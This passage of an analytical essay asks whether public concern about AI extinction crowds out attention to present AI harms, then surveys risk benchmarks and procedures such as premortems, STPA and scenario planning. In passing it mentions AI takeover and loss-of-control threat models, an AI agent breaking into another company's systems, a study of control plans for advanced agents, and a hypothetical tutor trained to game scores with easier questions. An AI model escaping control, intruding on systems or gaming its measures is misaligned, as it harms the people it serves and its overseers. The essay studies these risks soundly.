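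This result is some evidence against the idea that extinction draws public attention away from other risks. But the method can't measure whether it does, because people had to choose between messages, so the scores show only how the messages compare. People might also find an extinction story gripping without wanting to write to a politician about it. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to describe a danger. A single line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real lowered the average for the whole mental health theme.

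The result also suits the Seismic Foundation's strategy of winning public support by focusing on everyday harms and then pressing for rules that would reduce catastrophic risks too. Trippenbach and colleagues openly recommend using the availability heuristic for this. They discuss Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose suicide in 2025 led to a lawsuit over his use of a chatbot. They write that his story makes people think such deaths are more common than they may be, and they consider stories like it useful for raising the salience of AI.

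Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches up to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, apart from a peak in May 2023 when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. In August 2025, news about Raine set off a much larger rise in searches for "AI suicide". Searches for "AI extinction" and "AI regulation" rose at the same time, which is the opposite of displacement, although the researchers warn that search data are volatile.

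### A finite pool of worry or of attention

Psychologists were studying whether one worry displaces another long before ChatGPT. Elke Weber's idea of a "finite pool of worry" came from environmental research and seemed to fit the 2008 recession, when concern about climate change fell. The COVID-19 pandemic was a much bigger test because it gave people an enormous new worry within weeks.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious during the pandemic as before it. The average on the fourth measure, the seriousness of climate change for "you and your family", fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. During a lockdown, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future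 and 33% chose COVID-19.

Yet people talked about climate change much less. Evensen and colleagues also analysed about 124 million British tweets, and the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. Only about 1.5% of all the tweets contained "covid", too few to have halved the share for climate just by increasing the total. The pandemic probably drew attention away from climate change, but lockdowns also stopped the climate protests that people had been tweeting about.

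Weber and her co-authors tested the idea in the United States, Italy and China. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) reports that as attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but found little evidence for a finite pool of worry. Their earlier poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), describes 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. In both, climate change and terrorism lost attention as COVID-19 gained it, while unemployment and the economy also gained attention. People who became more worried about COVID-19 also tended to become more worried about climate change.

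Psychologists call this spread of worry from one danger to others affect generalisation. However, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, cites studies in which worry about climate change fell during the pandemic or armed conflicts. According to CU Boulder, the psychologist Leaf Van Boven and his colleagues found that directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even briefly, made it seem more frightening. If the reverse is also true, a harm that disappears from the news for years could come to seem less serious, and a survey 14 months later might not detect the change.

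A new subject draws attention from some subjects more than others. Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2026), in *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media*, followed 645.5 million reposts on the social network Bluesky before and after the conflict between Iran, the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. The pool of attention grew because many users who had rarely reposted about wars began to do so. Among existing users, attention to Israel and Palestine tended to rise along with attention to the new conflict, while other political subjects and non-political ones more consistently lost some of their share. Nearly half of the users who had focused on Ukraine, among the three conflicts studied, switched their focus to Iran. Some of these changes had reversed by the summer.

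AI harms could follow either pattern. Extinction risk and biased hiring software both involve AI, so a person who reads about one may come across the other. But they involve different experts, different laws and often different companies. Talk of extinction might therefore draw attention to other harms from the same few developers, such as chatbots that mislead teenagers, but not to a small company's biased hiring software.

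### Whether worries about AI rise together

Critics of the displacement claim argue that fear of extinction makes people care more about AI's other harms. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) find this intuitive, because a catastrophe could come about in many ways and anyone who takes it seriously has to consider several kinds of harm. (Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.) They point out that searches for AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew as interest in extinction increased.

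Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, used to argue that attention to one AI risk distracts from others, but now says he was wrong. He thinks neither public opinion nor policy has shown this effect, and that campaigners for AI ethics and AI safety have often benefited from each other's work despite their reluctance to cooperate.

The evidence that worries about AI raise one another is weaker than the evidence that they coexist. Polls show that large shares of the public worry about jobs, privacy and human survival at the same time, but general distrust of technology companies would also produce that result. The 0.18-point increase in Hoes and Gilardi's first study is better evidence, because the headlines caused it, though the later increases were smaller or uncertain.

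Interest in AI's present harms can grow even if debate about extinction draws attention away from them. Suppose newspapers printed 100 articles about biased software one year and 150 the next, but would have printed 200 without the extinction debate. Coverage would have grown by half, but the debate would still have displaced 50 articles. The release of ChatGPT increased interest in nearly everything to do with AI, so we would expect coverage of present harms to rise whether or not the extinction debate displaced some of it.

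### Front pages, committee time and money

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against one AI risk distracting individuals from others, but not as evidence against such distraction in funding, regulation or how institutions set their agendas.

People can be concerned about a problem without giving it priority. *Social learning drives underprioritization of collective challenges* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which two equally severe problems compete for priority. People learn about one mainly from others and about the other more from direct experience. In one simulation, a majority became concerned about the socially learned problem, but it still got lower priority. By the same reasoning, surveys could find that most people in a country care about biased software even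 though politicians there never address the problem.

Counts of news articles from 2022 to 2024 put a rough limit on how much coverage of present harms existential risks could have displaced. Existential risks appeared in about 7% of the articles that described harms from AI, so the loss would have been small even if each of those articles had replaced one about a present harm. However, existential risks may have had a larger share of front pages than of the total, and the counts end almost two years before Coxon resigned. Displacement in the news can also have serious effects, as when foreign disasters were less likely to bring American relief if they happened during the Olympics.

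Swoboda and colleagues cite two American examples when discussing legislation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses, even though warnings about extinction were prominent that year. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of his objections was that the vetoed bill overlooked smaller, specialised models that could be just as disruptive.

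These examples show that governments did not abandon present harms, but an executive order is a poor test of competition for space because its drafters can always add another section. A conference timetable is a better test because time is limited. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round-table discussions on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The existential risk discussions clearly took time that could have gone to present harms. The organisers said they chose this focus because other international bodies and national governments were already working on present harms, so the summit may have divided up the work without reducing the total.

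American state committees show no sign of extinction crowding out other subjects, since none of their 18 reports discussed AI pursuing its own goals. Crowding out is more likely to appear in Congress, where the bills under consideration in late 2026 concentrate on the most advanced models. If the committees that handle those bills hold fewer hearings on privacy or employment than in earlier years, while the total number of hearings stays the same, that would support Mollick's fear. Adding hearings, or dropping ones on unrelated subjects, would not support it.

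Funding gives some evidence that attention to one AI risk doesn't draw attention from others, at least in the short run. In August 2023, three months after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Ford's 2021 grant to the group was $0.57 million over five years. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. But grants take months to decide, so some of this money may reflect priorities from before the statement.

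An agenda can also change even when every subject stays on it. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that once policymakers assume AI with human-level general abilities is coming, that assumption constrains all their other choices. For example, they might still discuss jobs, but only as a matter of preparing workers for something inevitable.

Even with unlimited time, some remedies would conflict. Noema gives the example of a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download. It might help prevent a rogue AI from spreading, but it could also make AI systems less transparent and protect the largest companies from competition. Swoboda and colleagues reject most of the distraction argument but accept that such trade-offs may exist. For instance, removing biased and abusive text from training data could be a priority for reducing present harms but do little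 to prevent a takeover.

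## When unequal attention is a mistake

People who accuse others of availability bias usually mean that attention is going to the wrong harms, not just that it is unequal. Their argument runs:

1. Attention follows ease of recall.
2. Ease of recall is a poor guide to expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity.
3. So attention is misallocated.

Even if attention follows recall and recall is a poor guide, calling unequal attention a mistake still assumes that attention should be proportional to expected harm. People can also reach a sensible result by a poor method. Someone who buys smoke alarms only because a neighbour's house burned down may end up with the right number. And attention could go to the wrong harms for reasons unrelated to recall, such as lobbying.

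The claim that the harms easiest to recall get the most attention holds better for individuals than for institutions. Laboratory experiments changed people's estimates by changing what they recalled or imagined. But a machine takeover is among the easiest AI harms to picture, yet it got little news coverage from 2022 to 2024, and the state committees' reports didn't mention it.

Recall can be a reasonable guide to how common a harm is, since the deaths people knew of in their own circles matched national statistics fairly well. But it is often a poor guide to AI harms, because victims may not know that software was involved and some of the feared harms have not happened.

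### When a memorable event is evidence

An event can be both vivid and informative. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that companies contain their AI agents well or badly. Suppose also that the chance of an agent breaking into another company's systems in a given year is 10% if containment is good and 40% if it is bad. After one break-in, the official should raise the probability of bad containment from 50% to 80%. An official who worried more about AI agents after the attack on Hugging Face may therefore have been reasoning well.

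Reading about the same break-in fifty more times would make it much easier to recall, but the probability should stay at 80%. A film about a break-in should barely change that probability, since a screenwriter can invent one no matter how good the containment is.

Other things being equal, there is also more reason to expect a harm that has happened before than one that hasn't. The wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff showed that facial recognition can lead police to the wrong person. A gradual loss of human control would require a series of steps that nobody has seen completed, and any of them might fail. But an unlikely harm can still have the higher expected damage if it is large enough.

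### What a missing precedent shows

The absence of a past disaster is good evidence of safety only if a dangerous technology would probably have caused one by now. OpenAI released ChatGPT four years ago, and no AI system has killed a million people since. Four years without such a disaster would be 96% likely if the annual chance of one were 1%, and still 66% likely if it were 10%. That record is therefore only slight evidence for the lower figure. It is even weaker evidence about today's AI agents, which can do things that the chatbots of 2022 couldn't.

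A disaster that killed everyone would raise a further problem, because nobody could find one in their own past. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes history look too safe. In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it.

Imagine 200 planets like Earth. About 100 have an eruption, and people survive on ten of those, as well as on the 100 planets with no eruption. Only ten of the 110 planets with anyone left to study history have an eruption in their past, or one in 11. The survivors' records therefore suggest a 9% chance of an eruption, when the true figure is 5.5 times higher. If P is the probability of an eruption and Q is the probability of surviving it, the share of surviving planets with an eruption in their past is

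PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

As humanity's chance of surviving an eruption approaches zero, so does the chance that surviving humans will find one in their past, even if eruptions are common. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history should give us no confidence in estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this ignores how unlikely a long survival would be if such eruptions were common. With a 50% chance of an eruption in each period, humanity would survive ten periods about 0.25% of the time. With a 1-in-11 chance, it would survive them about 43% of the time. People who have survived that long have strong evidence for the lower figure. Thomas imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and treats its long survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. People on Earth know the same facts, so they should draw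 the same conclusion, even though they could never have observed their own extinction.

This matters outside volcanology. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle accelerators were safe because more energetic natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth in about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues reject that reasoning because nobody would be here to discuss it if the Earth had been destroyed. Thomas's argument implies that the Earth's long survival is evidence that such collisions are safe.

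Thomas's reply is persuasive for natural disasters, though it depends on disputed assumptions about how people should reason from their own existence. It offers little reassurance about AI, because it relies on a long record and advanced AI has a very short one. Ćirković and colleagues say that we can generally learn little about human-made dangers from deep history, and Thomas agrees that there is little evidence about new kinds of catastrophe.

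### Benchmarks for neglect

A critic who calls a harm neglected could use one of four benchmarks for how much attention it should get.

Incident counts are the most concrete benchmark, but they leave out unreported harms and harms that haven't happened. In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024), Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues used the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of more than 1,500 incidents and issues. They point out that companies have little incentive to report problems that could damage their reputation or expose them to lawsuits. A count also gives a wrongful arrest the same weight as a fraud with thousands of victims.

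Harm taxonomies can show that a newspaper or committee has left something out, but not how much attention it should have received. The MIT AI Risk Repository divides socioeconomic and environmental harms into six kinds, but privacy and security into only two. Giving each kind equal attention would give the first group three times as much as the second, just because of how the researchers divided them. Categories also reflect what their creators wanted to study, a criticism Abercrombie and colleagues make of earlier taxonomies. Their own deliberately covers near-term risks and documented harms, so it can't show whether extinction gets too little attention.

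The argument from availability assumes that attention should be proportional to expected harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites ISO 31000, an international risk management standard that advises organisations to put effort into reducing risks in proportion to expected harm. This works for car accidents, but nobody has reliable probabilities for the worst AI harms. The Forecasting Research Institute got two median answers from the public on the chance of extinction from AI, 2% and about one in 30 million. Among roughly 8 billion people, these imply 160 million and about 270 expected deaths. Critics could use the first figure to argue that extinction is badly neglected and the second to argue that it gets far too much attention.

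Calculating expected harm also requires a common unit for deaths, money and lost freedoms. For existential risk, the total depends heavily on whether it includes the people who would never be born.

### What 272 experts concluded

Expert judgement can fill some of these gaps. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from September to November 2025. Hung and colleagues compared these specialists' ratings of economic sectors with federal documents. The survey had three rounds. After each of the first two, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could change their own.

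For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the following five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or the global collapse of democracy. The experts answered first on the assumption that nobody would introduce new safeguards for AI, and then on the assumption that governments and companies would make cost-effective efforts. These five risks had the highest average severity:

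| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | Chance with cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

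The differences in average severity are too small to rank these five risks. The average is also a poor measure of expected harm. False information scores almost as high as dangerous capabilities, although the experts thought false information was much less likely to cause a catastrophe. And the scale has no level above a million deaths, so human extinction gets the same score as a disaster that kills a million people.

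The thresholds for money and deaths don't match well either. A loss of $100 billion counts as much as a million deaths, which implies a value of $100,000 per life, while American regulators usually use a figure in the millions. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent.

The experts disagreed most about the extremes, giving very different probabilities for catastrophe even though their average severity scores tended to fall near the middle of the scale. They disagreed more about power concentration, dangerous capabilities and AI pursuing its own goals than about harms that have happened before, such as cybercrime. One expert doubted that AI tools were advanced enough to create their own goals, while another thought a catastrophe from such goals quite likely without new safeguards.

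The experts also disagreed about which risks mattered most. When they each chose the three that concerned them most, the most popular choice was weapons and cyberattacks, but only 26.8% included it. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by this measure but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have chosen some risks because they were salient, since they could choose any risk on the list, including those outside their field. But the experts may also have cared about things the severity scale didn't measure.

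Availability could have affected the severity scores too. Saeri and colleagues note that people may find it easier to picture a security disaster reaching the catastrophic threshold than a gradual social change reaching it. Anyone who uses these scores to prove that the public overrates vivid dangers may therefore be comparing one biased judgement with another.

The probabilities may be too high as well. People who agree to take a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and specialists tend to give higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, though they used a much stricter threshold of 800 million deaths. The survey is useful for checking whether a policy agenda has missed a risk that many specialists take seriously, but it is too imprecise to show that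 a harm gets, say, twice as much attention as it should.

### The good that more attention would do

Where a government should send its next team of investigators depends on how much harm the team could prevent, which can't be determined from even perfect estimates of expected harm alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that bad medical advice from chatbots kills 1,000 people a year and accidents with warehouse robots kill 200. The first team to work on a problem finds the easiest improvements, so each later team saves fewer lives.

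| Team | Extra lives saved a year if it works on medical advice | Extra lives saved a year if it works on robots |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 40 |
| Second | 50 | 30 |
| Third | 25 | 20 |
| Fourth | 12 | 10 |
| Fifth | 6 | 5 |
| Sixth | 3 | 2 |

Medical advice kills five times as many people as robots do, so a government that divided six teams in proportion to deaths would put five on medical advice and one on robots. Together they would save 193 + 40 = 233 lives a year. Three teams on each problem would save 175 + 90 = 265, which is 32 more. But if nothing could make the robots safer, all six teams should work on medical advice.

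The same reasoning can support either side of the argument about AI. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely could still want more research on it if few people have studied it and the first projects would be unusually productive. Even a person who considers extinction the greatest danger could prefer to spend the next dollar fixing biased hiring software, if they know how to do that but have no useful way to reduce the risk of extinction.

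Returns don't always diminish this steadily. A campaign may achieve nothing until it has enough support to pass a law, as happened with the Superfund law after Love Canal. Early research on a poorly understood harm can also be worth more than the lives it saves directly, because it shows whether further work is worthwhile. The effects of public attention are harder to predict than those of a team of investigators, since another hundred articles about a danger may lead to a useful law or just frighten people.

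Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how easily anyone could reduce each risk, and their two sets of probabilities only hint at the answer. Cost-effective safeguards lowered the estimated chance of catastrophe from competition by about ten percentage points, but left the estimate for environmental harm at 12%. The risk from competition may be easier to reduce, but the researchers warn that risks with higher starting probabilities also had more room to fall. The experts may also have had different safeguards in mind.

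### Errors to correct or values to respect

People who agree about the likely number of deaths can still disagree about which harms matter most. In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein attributed many public fears to errors in quick, intuitive thinking. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), a retrospective by his critics, he wanted to give politically insulated expert agencies as much power over risk regulation as possible, because he expected their staff to reason more carefully. Sunstein also argues that people neglect some serious dangers and fear trivial ones.

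Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, object that cultural worldviews shape experts' judgements as well as the public's. They argue that a democracy can't simply dismiss what people fear as faulty reasoning. Kahan (2008) contrasts the "irrational weigher" theory, in which an emotional reaction is a poor substitute for careful thought, with the "cultural evaluator" theory, in which it expresses what a danger means to someone, given their values.

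Both theories are right about some judgements. The students who thought accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes were wrong about a number, whatever their cultural values. But Slovic found that people also care whether a danger is uncontrollable or falls unfairly on certain groups. Someone may know that online fraud costs more than biased hiring software and still want regulators to deal with the software first, because they think it is worse to shut people out of work unfairly than to take their money. More accurate figures would give them no reason to change their mind.

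One difficulty with Kahan and Slovic's position is that if worldviews also influence what people believe about the facts, a government that defers to public fears may be deferring to mistakes. Kahan and colleagues concede that expert cost-benefit analysis may have the important advantage of keeping regulation from becoming a contest over whose vision of society the law endorses. They wanted procedures that would make regulation rational and still respect different worldviews, but said these would be difficult to design.

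Sunstein's approach works well for dangers like contaminated water, where an agency can measure exposure and count illnesses, but less well for an AI takeover. Experts disagree widely about the probability of a takeover, and there are no past cases to show who is right, so the agency would have to choose which experts to rely on. That choice could bring in the same conflicts over values that an insulated agency is supposed to avoid.

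## Group procedures for finding harms that have been missed

Saeri and colleagues asked specialists to rate a fixed list of risks, so a harm missing from the list got no score, however serious it was. Groups can look for missing harms with several procedures, most of which come from engineering, business or military planning. These procedures address different reasons for missing a harm. For example, people may keep quiet about a danger, forget a whole category, or never have met anyone the harm would affect.

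### Writing before talking

The simplest approach is to put people in a room and ask them to call out ideas, but they may produce more by working alone. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) describes a 1958 experiment in which some people brainstormed for 12 minutes in groups of four and others did so alone. The researchers combined the lists of four people who had worked alone, counting repeated ideas once. These combined lists had nearly twice as many different ideas as the groups produced. The experiment was the first test of a claim by Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, that the average person could think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

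Diehl and Stroebe list 22 experiments of this kind. People working separately produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the four ties all involved groups of two. The evidence on quality is less clear. People working separately had a higher total quality score in all six studies that measured it, but that score depends heavily on the number of ideas, and results for average quality were inconsistent. Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991) combined the earlier research in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* and concluded that talking groups, especially large ones, did worse on both quantity and quality.

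People who brainstorm aloud in a group tend to produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. They may fear criticism, leave the work to others, or, while waiting to speak, forget an idea or decide it isn't worth mentioning. Diehl and Stroebe tested all three explanations and found that waiting accounted for most of the loss. A committee looking for AI harms can avoid much of this loss by having everyone list harms in silence before anyone speaks.

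### The premortem

The psychologist Gary Klein included silent writing in the premortem, a procedure for people who have noticed a weakness in a plan but don't want to seem disloyal. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, gives these steps:

1. The team hears the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone writes down every reason they can think of, including ones that would normally be impolitic.
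4. Each person in turn reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all.
5. The manager uses the list to improve the plan.

In one session, a man who had said nothing during a long planning meeting pointed out that a program for planning air campaigns would take hours to run on some laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster method but had been reluctant to mention it.

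Klein supports the premortem with a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, in which people gave about 30% more reasons for an outcome if they imagined that it had already happened. Klein says they became 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons, but Collins points out in *The premortem* that the increase was in the number of reasons, and that the researchers did not assess how good the reasons were. If a team lists 13 dangers instead of ten, the extra three may be real or far-fetched.

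Mitchell and colleagues also found that people gave longer explanations, with more specific incidents, for a definite event than for a possible one. Placing the event in the past made little difference by itself. A leader might therefore do just as well by saying that the project is certain to fail next year as by saying that it has already failed.

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the full procedure in 2010. They asked 178 students to evaluate a plan for handling an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five methods. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. Lower confidence is useful if people were overconfident, but it doesn't show that they found the right problems.

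Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* provides better evidence on finding risks. In the experiment, which Collins describes in detail, teams of four to six drawn from 101 experienced managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to give a torpedo a fuse that would set it off near its target, not just on contact. A panel of experts judged the results without knowing which method each team had used. Premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did, and were better at finding the risks that people on a real project of this kind had missed. But there were only about 20 teams, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

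The procedure may also direct attention away from a team's own mistakes. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less confident, but they tended to blame causes outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and were no more likely than others to try to improve their results. Participants were judging their individual performance, so teams may behave differently. Still, an AI company could easily list careless users and hostile hackers but leave out its own rushed testing.

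Public evidence of government premortems comes mainly from outside AI. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) recommend the method for national security strategy. Miller led a team that used it in about two dozen reviews of American military concepts, and reports that the team learned something every time. But Miller and Rosenblum ran their government sessions quietly and kept no written record, because a leak could undermine support for the strategy. Outsiders can't check which new dangers the sessions identified or whether anyone changed a plan as a result. If officials have held premortems on AI policy, they may have had the same reason to keep them private.

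### Working through a harm taxonomy

A premortem depends on what the participants already know, so it will miss environmental damage if none of them thinks of it. The team can use a harm taxonomy as a reminder. For each category, they ask how the system could cause that kind of harm and to whom, then write down either a specific case or a reason why the category doesn't apply. The MIT AI Risk Repository, for example, has seven broad categories divided into 24 narrower ones.

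The quality of the prompts depends on how people made the list. Abercrombie and colleagues describe a working group of more than 25 volunteers who met at least every two weeks and produced nine categories with 69 subdivisions. Members classified real incidents separately, compared the cases they disagreed on, and revised the definitions. This process tests whether people can apply the categories consistently, but there is little direct evidence on whether a team with the list finds more harms than a team without it. The car experiment gives some indirect evidence that a list helps, because people who couldn't see the ignition branch mostly failed to allow for ignition faults.

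No list of AI harms stays complete. Abercrombie and colleagues quote the United Nations' advisory body on AI, which called a comprehensive list of AI risks for all time a "fool's errand". The MIT repository, first released in 2024, had no separate category for harms that arise between AI agents until the researchers added one in 2025. A team that treated the 2024 version as complete would have had no prompt to consider whether two companies' agents might collude on prices.

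In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a checklist of 12 risks from generative AI. It includes environmental impacts and "homogenization", meaning undesirable sameness in what AI systems produce. The second entry might prompt a reader to think of hiring programs that all reject the same person. The checklist is voluntary guidance, so companies don't have to act on it. Politicians can also have items removed from official lists. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the broader framework on which the checklist is based.

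### A tutoring tool for schools

Suppose a school district plans to give 20,000 pupils an AI tutor for mathematics and writing. Four teachers, two engineers and the official who buys the district's software hold a premortem. The leader asks them to imagine that it is two years later and the district has abandoned the tutor in disgrace. They write down why this happened, then work through the seven categories of the MIT repository. The results below are invented.

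| Category | Harms from the premortem | Harms added with the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfairly low marks for pupils who are still learning English | None |
| Privacy and security | A leak of pupils' conversations | A guess that a pupil has a learning disability, which stays in her school record |
| Misinformation | A wrong method for dividing fractions | The same one-sided account of a war in every classroom |
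| Malicious use | None | A pupil who uses the tutor to write messages in a classmate's style |
| Human–computer interaction | Homework that the tutor does for pupils, and no help for a boy who mentions self-harm | Pupils who no longer choose what to read |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | A threefold price rise once the schools depend on the tutor | Fewer jobs for teaching assistants, and the electricity the tutor uses |
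| System failures and limitations | A breakdown in exam week | Easier questions from a tutor that its developers trained to raise scores |

In the premortem, the group identified harms that would embarrass the district or disrupt its plans. The group then used the taxonomy to add several harms that could happen even if everyone considered the tutor a success. For example, teaching assistants could lose their jobs even if scores rose and parents were delighted. People who are explaining why a project failed have little reason to think of such harms.

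On the other hand, a group that had started with the taxonomy might have missed the price rise, because none of its categories covers a supplier's bargaining power over one school district. Holding the premortem first lets people draw on local knowledge before the taxonomy influences their thinking. The team still has to judge how likely each harm is, since a longer list can make a danger seem greater than it is.

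### Hazards in a system whose parts all work

Both procedures can miss a harm that arises from the way parts of a system interact. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is meant for this problem. A team looking at the tutor would work through four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent, such as a pupil's death, and the conditions that could lead to them, such as a pupil in danger without any adult knowing.
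2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. The company updates the tutor, the tutor alerts a counsellor, and the counsellor contacts the pupil.
3. For each action in the diagram, ask what happens if it doesn't occur, occurs when it shouldn't, comes at the wrong time, or stops too soon or goes on too long.
4. Work out how each of these could come about.

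At the third step, the team might consider an alert that arrives on the first day of the summer holidays. The tutor has recognised the danger and sent the message correctly. The counsellor reads every message during term but not during the holidays, so the boy gets no help until September. An engineer who tested only the tutor would have missed this problem.

Leveson and John Thomas write in their 2018 handbook that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found the same causes of accidents and many more, often involving software. In some comparisons, the analysts didn't know that an accident had already happened, and only STPA identified its cause. These results are encouraging, although Leveson and Thomas are the method's leading advocates. Leveson also describes a case in which two people spent five months applying STPA to a new American missile defence system and found so many ways it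 could launch a missile by accident that its deployment was delayed by six months.

For AI, the work is at an earlier stage. In 2025 Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published plan, co-written by researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute, for keeping control of an advanced AI agent. He concluded that the method could find causes that a less structured analysis might miss, but his study was a demonstration and had no comparison group. The method also requires a diagram of the system, which is possible to draw for a school's AI tutor but much harder for a national economy in which people gradually lose influence.

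### Looking further ahead

Groups also miss harms because they stop at the first effect or assume that the rest of the world will stay the same. The Futures Wheel, described in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026), addresses the first habit. A group writes a trend in the middle of a page, asks what would happen next, and writes the answers in a ring around it. The group then asks the same question about each answer, until there are three rings.

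If AI tutors became common, for instance, fewer families would pay university students to teach their children. Fewer students would then discover that they enjoy teaching, and schools could later struggle to recruit teachers. Hardly anyone would think of this harm by listing the tutor's faults.

In the version of the Futures Wheel that Govers and colleagues describe, the group adds a first-ring effect only if everyone finds it plausible. This keeps the page manageable, but it also lets one sceptic exclude an unfamiliar harm and everything that might have followed from it. Recording disputed effects in another colour would be safer. Govers and colleagues found few studies of structured brainstorming for assessing AI's effects, and they also tested it with AI assistance. They mention that the United Nations Futures Lab uses the Futures Wheel in work on AI policy, and that the European Commission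 uses a commercial platform that includes it. These uses show that officials find the method convenient, but an example of a harm they would otherwise have missed would be stronger evidence that it works.

Scenario planning counters the assumption that only one future is likely. In a common version, a group picks two important uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how strictly governments regulate it. Combining the two extremes of each gives four possible futures. The group writes a story about each future, then asks how a planned policy would perform in it.

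In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) tested this in workshops with transport experts at three American agencies. The experts judged proposed investments, such as roads and ports, over a 30-year period. They first studied one scenario in detail, then heard how the same investments fared in the others. In two workshops, the experts changed 55% and 69% of their judgements, but their confidence did not rise or fall overall. In the third, the share of recommendations for the least flexible kind of investment fell from 65% to 50%.

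More worryingly, studying a single scenario may make people favour investments suited to it. At one workshop, experts studied one future, and some of their judgements changed. Of the changed judgements about investments useful in that future, 63% became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgements. Someone who reads only a scenario about rogue AI, or only one about mass unemployment, may likewise prepare for that future and neglect others. The study had no control group, so a day of ordinary discussion might have produced some of the same changes.

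In experiments with students, scenarios made people less confident in one study and more confident in another. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 management students and found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. None of these results shows that people found more overlooked harms. Crawford (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning*, reports that the background material organisers give participants can dramatically alter the futures participants describe.

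The British government published five scenarios for AI in 2030 around the time of its AI Safety Summit in 2023. One described widespread job losses, another widespread criminal misuse, and a third a future in which AI disappoints. The scenarios covered much more than a loss of control over AI, but the summit still concentrated on existential risk. The government also announced an AI Safety Institute that autumn, but it grew out of a taskforce that ministers had announced in the spring, so the scenarios probably weren't the reason for it.

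### Asking experts and the public

In a meeting of experts, junior members may defer to a famous professor. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, avoids this by keeping answers anonymous. An organiser sends each expert the same questions, then circulates a summary of the answers and the reasons for them. The experts can revise their answers, usually over two or more rounds.

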